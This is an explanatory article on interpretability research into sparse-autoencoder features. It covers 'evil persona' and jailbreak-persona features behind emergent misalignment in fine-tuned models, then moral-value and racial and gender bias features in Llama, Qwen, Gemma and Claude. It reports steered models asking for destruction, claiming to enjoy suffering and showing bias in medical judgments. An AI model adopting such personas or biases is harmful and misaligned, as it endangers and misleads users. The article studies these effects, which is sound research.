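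In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also studied the features whose activity had fallen most. The largest fall was in a feature that is strongly active where an assistant's reply begins. Restoring it brought misaligned and incoherent replies below 1 per cent in all the badly trained models. Many of the features that could restore good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when turned down, so they seem to protect against misalignment rather than simply being its opposite. One of the ten best at restoring good behaviour was a feature for sad news, which promotes words such as "tragic" and "unfortunately".

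### Arditi's search in open models

GPT-4o is not an open model, so visitors can't look up its toxic persona on Neuronpedia. The closest counterparts come from Arditi and Chen's *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025). They fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on bad medical advice and computed the average change in activity at the last token before the reply. They kept only the features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to this change, which reduced 131,072 features per layer to 200. Claude then wrote descriptions of the remaining features and rated their relevance to misalignment, and the researchers steered with the features while the model answered 32 two-option questions. Using these results, they chose ten features by hand for each model, at layer 11 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen.

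Llama's feature 87027 is labeled "evil persona". With this feature turned up, Llama asked for widespread destruction when offered one wish, and invited Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot to dinner. Turning up a Qwen feature for cruelty made the model claim to enjoy suffering. These are single examples, but switching off all ten features made the badly trained models misbehave less often, though they still misbehaved sometimes.

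Some features on the list don't stand for anything harmful. Llama's feature 33274 responds to jailbreaks that ask for an "AntiGPT", and also to opposites and antonyms in general. Feature 110281 responds to requests for nonsense. With this feature turned up, Llama's advice for making a quick buck began with folding a paper clip 17 times to open a temporal rift.

A larger problem with the comparison is that many of the same features also rose after training on good medical advice. They rose more after bad advice, but part of the change may come from fine-tuning of any kind. The features don't depend much on the random seed, though. When Arditi and Chen repeated the training with three seeds, all ten Llama features were among the top 200 each time, and nine of the ten Qwen features appeared with at least two of the seeds.

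### The 2026 replication

Vetter and colleagues dealt with the good-advice problem by comparing two versions of each model, one trained on bad advice and one on good advice in the same field. They did this for medicine, law and computer security in four chat models. Two were the models Arditi used, with the same SAEs, and the others were Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, with SAEs from the Gemma Scope suites. Training on bad advice made the models misbehave in 17 to 35 per cent of replies.

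They started with the 200 features that differed most for each field. They then read the labels from Neuronpedia, or had GPT-5-mini write them where none existed, and chose about 30 candidates per model for steering. They prioritized features with labels about jailbreaks, manipulation, toxicity and sarcasm, and features that appeared in more than one field.

About 20 per cent of the candidate features made a well-behaved model misbehave. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature the researchers call "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" caused misbehaviour in 62 per cent of replies, almost twice the highest rate from bad training. Three of the four Llama features that caused misbehaviour, and one Qwen feature, were among those Arditi and Chen had reported.

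For three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features from the same pool. The table gives the highest rate of misbehaviour each feature reached with no more than 10 per cent incoherent replies, averaged over features:

| Model | Random features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.06% | 4.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 2.22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20% | 3.28% |

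The averages for selected features are low because most of them had no effect, but they are still far above the averages for random features. Promising candidates were tested at some extra steering strengths, which gave them a small advantage, but this can hardly account for such a large difference.

This is the clearest evidence that labels can help to find features that affect moral behaviour. But four in five features failed even though they had a suitable label and had changed in the misaligned models, so a label guarantees little. A larger rise in activity didn't predict a stronger effect either. Vetter and colleagues didn't steer with suitably labelled features from outside the pool, the kind a visitor searching by label would usually find.

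Features that caused misbehaviour when turned up couldn't always remove it when turned down. Turning down one Gemma 2 feature brought misbehaviour in the badly trained models close to 1 per cent, but the features that caused the most misbehaviour in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to restore good behaviour across all three fields.

It is also unclear whether the models really adopt a character. The steered Gemma 3 called itself a "harmful assistant", but it sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical, as an actor might. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the persona features most and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did.

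*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also discusses explanations that don't involve a persona. In one, training on bad advice strengthens harmful features only because their directions lie close to those of the features being trained. According to the paper, nobody has measured this process directly. Steering can't show which explanation is right, because it tests what a feature can cause, not how training strengthened it.

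### Checking the evil persona on Neuronpedia

Feature 87027 would be easy to overlook on Neuronpedia. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled it "don", perhaps from the first part of "don't". Arditi then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate a second label, about violent, destructive or unethical actions and intentions. Neither label mentions a character, and the words the feature promotes, which include "_updates", "likes" and "Libraries", don't suggest one. Only the feature's list, "Misaligned Persona", and the accompanying note, "Evil Persona", point to Arditi's finding.

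Arditi and Chen based their finding on strong activity on chat prompts that asked the model to play an evil version of itself. The Neuronpedia pages were set up to show examples from general text instead, and this page showed no examples.

Visitors can use the test box to check which label fits better by comparing the feature's activity on a request to play a villain, a request to play a cheerful pirate and a news report of a violent crime. "Evil persona" is the better description if the feature is active only on the villain request, and Claude's label is better if the feature is equally active on the news report.

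A visitor could also strengthen feature 87027 while asking harmless questions, then do the same with random features for comparison. The original comparison is harder to repeat because the feature page has no data from the model trained on bad medical advice. Repeating it requires using Arditi and Chen's code and fine-tuning a model again.

Searching by label can be tested directly on the Qwen SAE. Neuronpedia labels its feature 13977 "villains", but that feature is not among Arditi and Chen's ten. They chose feature 89766 instead, which responds to fictional villains such as Sauron. Steering with each feature at several strengths on the same prompts would show whether the one with the obvious label works as well as the one found by comparing models.

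## Do features for care, fairness and bias hold up in controlled studies?

Features for moral values and social bias can also change a model's answers, but the changes often go beyond what the features' labels suggest. Researchers chose features by contrasting moral scenarios with breaches of convention, then used them to shift models' answers to a questionnaire about values. In other studies, features that seemed to represent morality mostly responded to the word "morally", and switching off features for race barely reduced bias in realistic medical tasks.

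### From scenarios to features

Moral Foundations Theory, which comes from psychology, divides moral concerns into five kinds:

- Care: suffering, kindness and cruelty
- Fairness: justice, rights and cheating
- Loyalty: allegiance to a group and betrayal of it
- Authority: respect for leaders and traditions
- Sanctity: purity, disgust and degradation

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues looked for these foundations in 14 models and tested SAE features in four. They used Llama Scope for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen-Scope (a suite from Alibaba's Qwen team) for the base version of Qwen3 30B, and Arditi's SAEs for the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

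The researchers began with one-sentence scenarios from a standard psychological test, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5-mini wrote more in the same style and experts reviewed them, which gave just over 200 scenarios for each moral foundation. Another 216 scenarios describe behaviour that breaks social norms but isn't immoral. For each foundation and layer, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from the model's activity on the last token of each scenario, using the social-norm scenarios as the comparison. These are a better comparison than neutral text because people disapprove of the behaviour in both sets, so general disapproval should mostly cancel out. Differences in subject don't cancel out, though. Many care scenarios describe mockery, for example, so the care vector may partly represent ridicule.

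The vectors were only modestly good at recognising moral language in Reddit posts that people had labelled. In a typical base model, authority posts scored higher than comparison posts about 61 per cent of the time, and loyalty posts did so about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These figures come from each vector's best layer.

Yu and colleagues then chose the ten features at each sampled layer whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to the vector. GPT-5.1 labelled each feature based on the web passages that activated it most strongly, and assigned it to a foundation if the evidence was strong enough. Three psychology experts and two computer science students checked the assignments and corrected about 8 per cent.

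Some of the labels fit well, such as "Graphic descriptions of extreme suffering and atrocity" for care. Others are hard to connect with morality. The features assigned to fairness include one for "Evidence strength, grading, and quality of studies", and a Qwen feature for low-calorie, nutritious food was assigned to care. "Fairness" may have been used to mean both grading a medical study fairly and treating people fairly.

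The paper is also inconsistent about feature 90260, at layer 19 of the chat version of Llama. An appendix gives it as an example of a care feature for emotional distress, but a table lists it as an authority feature for "Organizational management systems, methods, and processes". Two other features, 44965 at layer 23 and 88535 at layer 27, appear in the tables for both versions of Llama, with different labels. Different teams trained the SAEs for the two versions, so their feature numbers should be unrelated, and two matches in such short lists are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Anyone following up these features should check the numbers first.

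### Moving the questionnaire answers

To steer with the ten features, Yu and colleagues added up their directions, rescaled the sum to length one, and added multiples of it to the model's activity. The largest multiple was a fifth of the activity's usual length at that layer. The model then rated statements from a questionnaire on moral values from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated its expected rating from the probability of each number:

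score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

They measured how quickly a foundation's score rose as they increased the strength, and did the same with the full vector. In 17 of the 20 combinations of four models and five foundations, the features moved the answers at least as much as the vector did. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 3.5 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the combined direction affects the answers, but it says little about any one feature. The researchers picked the features because they resembled the vector, and adding them up strengthens the resemblance. Suppose the ten directions are at right angles to one another and each has a cosine similarity of c with the vector. The similarity between their sum and the vector is then:

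10c / √10 ≈ 3.16c

If each of the ten features has a similarity of 0.2 to the vector, their sum has a similarity of 0.63. Ten features that each have little in common with the vector can add up to a rough copy of it, and the vector already shifted the answers in most cases. It is also possible that one feature could produce most of the effect, with the other nine adding little or nothing.

The features often did better than the vector, and resemblance doesn't explain why. Yu and colleagues suggest that the vector averages out signals that the features preserve. But they used the same questionnaire to choose the layer where each method had the largest effect and to report the results, which exaggerates both effects. They also don't report steering with ten random features, which would show how much any strong steering changes the ratings.

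Steering might also have changed how the model uses the rating scale. The researchers scored each intervention on the foundation it was meant to affect, so a direction that made the model choose higher numbers regardless of the question would have looked successful for all five foundations. They corrected for differences in scale use in a second questionnaire about general values, but describe no such correction for the moral one. Checking whether the care features raised care ratings more than fairness ratings would help show whether this happened.

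Even a clean result would only cover the model's answers about values. A model that rates a statement about compassion 5 may still help a user humiliate a colleague. The researchers tested whether steering carried over to other questions, but they steered with a vector from authority to care rather than with SAE features. On the general values questionnaire, the answers moved in the predicted direction in 76 per cent of cases. On a question about political views, they did so in only 4 of the 14 models.

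### Features for the word "morally"

Breaches of convention are one kind of comparison for testing moral features. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used several in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* to test whether supposedly moral features respond to moral content, to judgments of any kind, or to the word "morally". They studied 14 SAEs, one from Llama Scope and the rest trained for the project on small Llama and Qwen models.

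Their first search used pairs of phrases followed by "is morally", where one version of the phrase described better conduct than the other. They kept the features that reacted more to a change of conduct in a moral pair than to a change in a neutral pair, such as from summer to winter weather in Paris. This gave between 37 and 222 features in each SAE. In one SAE for Llama 3.2 1B, swapping the last word of the prompts showed what the features were tracking:

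| Phrase | Last word | Average activity of the features |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | morally | 0.150 |
| About another norm, such as manners | morally | 0.108 |
| Neutral | morally | 0.096 |
| Moral | typically | 0.007 |
| Neutral | a neutral word | 0.001 |

The features responded far more to a phrase's last word than to its subject. Liga and colleagues then tested them on 227 new pairs, which five people had checked without knowing the intended categories. In every SAE, when both kinds of phrase ended in "morally", those that judged nobody's conduct activated the features at least 70 per cent as strongly as moral phrases did. "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated the features strongly, while a moral phrase without the word barely activated them. The features were about four-fifths as active on "ethically" as on "morally", and half as active on "socially".

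A visitor to Neuronpedia could easily make the same mistake by testing a feature on sentences such as "Stealing is morally wrong". They could quickly check for it with a sentence about a morally good harvest, or with a description of a theft that uses no moral vocabulary. Similar checks would work for feature 3554 and the word "evil".

The results depended heavily on what the moral phrases were compared with. When Liga and colleagues looked for features that distinguished moral phrases from phrases about other norms, rather than from neutral phrases, the features they found did respond more strongly to moral content in 11 of the 14 SAEs. In a separate test, the researchers chose features of this kind using half of the new pairs and measured the effect of removing them on the other half. When the prompt contained no moral word, removing the features weakened the model's preference for the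 better conduct by 5 to 10 per cent in four of the ten SAEs tested, and had little or no effect on other judgments.

These features therefore seem to have a small effect that is specific to moral judgments. Liga and colleagues also located ten attention heads in each model, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Removing the ten heads weakened the preference by about a fifth and impaired judgments about prudence, manners, taste and evidence at least as much. The models appear to use largely the same components for moral judgments as for these other kinds.

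This doesn't overturn the questionnaire result. The scenarios behind Yu and colleagues' vectors don't end in "morally", and the comparison scenarios have the same format, so the word can't explain the features they found. Liga and colleagues consider the two sets of findings compatible. Their SAEs captured very little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so the models may contain moral information that these features miss.

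### Social bias in Claude

In October 2024, before most of the open-model studies, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. The researchers chose the features by the texts that activated them, much as a visitor to Neuronpedia would, and varied the steering strength from −20 to 20. Claude's accuracy on two knowledge tests stayed fairly stable for all 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5. Beyond that range, it fell sharply.

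Within the range, many features had the expected effect, but some had effects on other subjects that were just as large. The table shows what happened as the strength rose from −5 to 5:

| Feature | Expected subject | Another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score rose by 10% | Age bias score rose by 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers rose by 50% | Anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6% |
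| Immigrants taking jobs from native workers | Anti-immigration answers changed by 3.9% | |

The abortion feature affected answers about immigration more than five times as much as the immigration feature did. The name "gender bias awareness" is also misleading, because the feature increases gender bias.

An example in Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) suggests how this can happen. Without steering, Claude used both "he" and "she" in its completions of a sentence about a nurse. At a steering strength of 5, it used "she" and explained that women have historically dominated nursing. At 12, it drifted into discussing elementary school teachers. The feature brought up gender in the workplace, along with the stereotype. As with features for talk of deception, visitors can't tell from a label that names a subject which way the behaviour will move.

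The most useful features for reducing bias had labels that didn't mention bias. Turning up features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives lowered the scores for all nine kinds of social bias tested. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced the age bias score by 17 per cent and the disability score by 7 per cent, but the overall score fell by only about 3 per cent. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy on the bias test.

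Prompts can also have side effects on other subjects. When Durmus and colleagues instructed Claude to support abortion rights in general, it chose anti-immigration answers 16 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent when they instructed it to oppose abortion in general. Neither prompt mentioned immigration. Opinions on the two issues often go together in what people write, so the model may have learnt to link them, and a feature for one would then naturally affect the other.

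Anthropic acknowledges that all the tests were multiple-choice, that the scores were noisy, and that steering changed how Claude read the question as well as how it answered. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, which compares steering against social bias in different models, reports that steering suppressed stereotypes in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones, so a lower overall bias score doesn't always mean that steering suppressed stereotypes.

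### Changing a pronoun

A bias test can also be too easy. *Bias mitigation in language models by steering features* describes a hackathon project that used Goodfire's tool to reduce gender bias in Llama 3 8B. The participant contrasted sentences about a nurse that differed only in whether they used "she" or "he", and found a feature labelled "Masculine pronouns, especially capitalized 'He'". After a small adjustment to this feature, the model wrote about a babysitter who left a voicemail for "his mom", and "he" and "she" became almost equally likely.

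The contrast correctly identified the difference between the sentences, which was a pronoun. But making "he" more likely doesn't show that the model has stopped associating babysitting with women. Testing the same setting on "The mother was very busy that day, so" would be informative, because a feature that merely promotes "he" might do so there too. The finding is informal and based on a few examples, and its author calls for proper benchmarks.

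*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* makes a similar objection to a better-known experiment. SHIFT removes unwanted SAE features from a classifier, and its developers showed that removing gender features made a biased classifier less biased. The paper argues that an SAE containing only features for particular tokens could have passed this test. Success would then show that the SAE has features for words such as "she", but not that it has a feature for gender bias.

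### Race in medical notes

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for race features using hospital notes, only 4.3 per cent of which mention race. They trained a classifier on the activity of Gemma Scope features in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to predict whether a patient was Black or white, then looked at the features the classifier relied on most.

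In both models, the top feature was about African-American identity. Besides "Black" and "African-American", it was active on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. On its own, the feature distinguished the two groups of patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, well above chance but far from reliable.

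Ahsan and Wallace then asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. Turning up the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 points in the 9B model. Turning up features for white identity changed it by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason, so steering revealed an influence that the explanations left out.

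The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The feature was already active on gunshot wounds and arrests, so its direction may carry some information about violence as well as race. If so, turning it up could make a patient seem more violent both through a racial stereotype and by adding information about violence directly. The researchers could separate the two by writing the patient's race into the note and asking the same question about belligerence.

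They did make that kind of change in other tasks, with much smaller effects. They wrote each patient's race into otherwise identical notes, and asked about three medical conditions and about pain relief. In all five combinations of task and model, race changed the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", by between 0.15 and 0.51. For an evenly split model, a change of 0.15 towards "yes" would raise the probability of that answer from 50 to 54 per cent, and a change of 0.51 would raise it to 62 per cent. One of the five differences favoured Black patients, because the 2B model was more willing to give them pain relief.

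The features were useful for reducing bias in a simple task. When the models invented a patient with a given condition, they made nearly all the patients Black. Ahsan and Wallace compared switching off the main race feature with adding a request to avoid stereotypes:

| Condition | Model | Black patients, no change | With the request | With the feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
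| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The feature did better than the request every time, although the researchers had chosen conditions on which it was strongly active. The request did better in the tasks with real notes and treatment decisions. Switching off all the race features they had identified, seven in one model and nine in the other, made no difference to the bias in three of the five cases and reduced the gap by 0.03 and 0.05 in the other two. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four cases and overcorrected in the fifth.

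One explanation Ahsan and Wallace offer is that simple tasks depend on a few race features, while in longer notes race is mixed up with medical information. Removing the information about race would then also remove medical facts the model needs. The features are therefore more useful for discovering a possible bias than for correcting it.

### What a label search would have found

None of these studies directly compared features found by a label search with features found by a controlled contrast on the same moral question. The feature labels still give some idea of what a search would have missed.

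Loyalty is the clearest case. GPT-5.1 didn't confidently assign any feature to loyalty in the four models that Yu and colleagues examined, yet steering with the ten features closest to the loyalty vector changed the models' answers about loyalty. A search of the feature labels for "loyalty" might have returned nothing. The researchers attribute the lack of loyalty features to their limited sample of web texts, so better labels might reveal some. The ten features may also have nothing to do with loyalty individually, with only their sum resembling it.

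A label search would probably have found the main race feature, since its strongest association is with African-American identity. But a visitor wouldn't have learned from the label that the feature is also associated with cocaine and gunshot wounds, which the researchers found only when they ran it on hospital notes.

Labels written for general text can also hide features that matter in a particular field. Neuronpedia labels feature 14880, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In the hospital notes, Ahsan and Wallace found that it was often active on mentions of heart valve replacements. Another feature, labelled as about highway development, responded to mentions of blood flow and to words such as "bypass". Someone studying bias in medicine, hiring or criminal justice would do better to run texts from that field through the model and relabel the active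 features than to search the existing labels.

Choosing features with a controlled contrast doesn't guarantee better steering either. In AxBench, features chosen by how well they detected a concept worked slightly worse for steering than features chosen by their labels. A sound test of fairness features would steer one model with three sets of ten: features with "fairness" in their labels, features closest to a fairness vector, and random features. Researchers would choose the layer and strength using half of the questions and measure the effect on the other half. They could then have the model make a decision, such as how to divide a bonus between two employees, to see whether its behavior changes along with its stated values.
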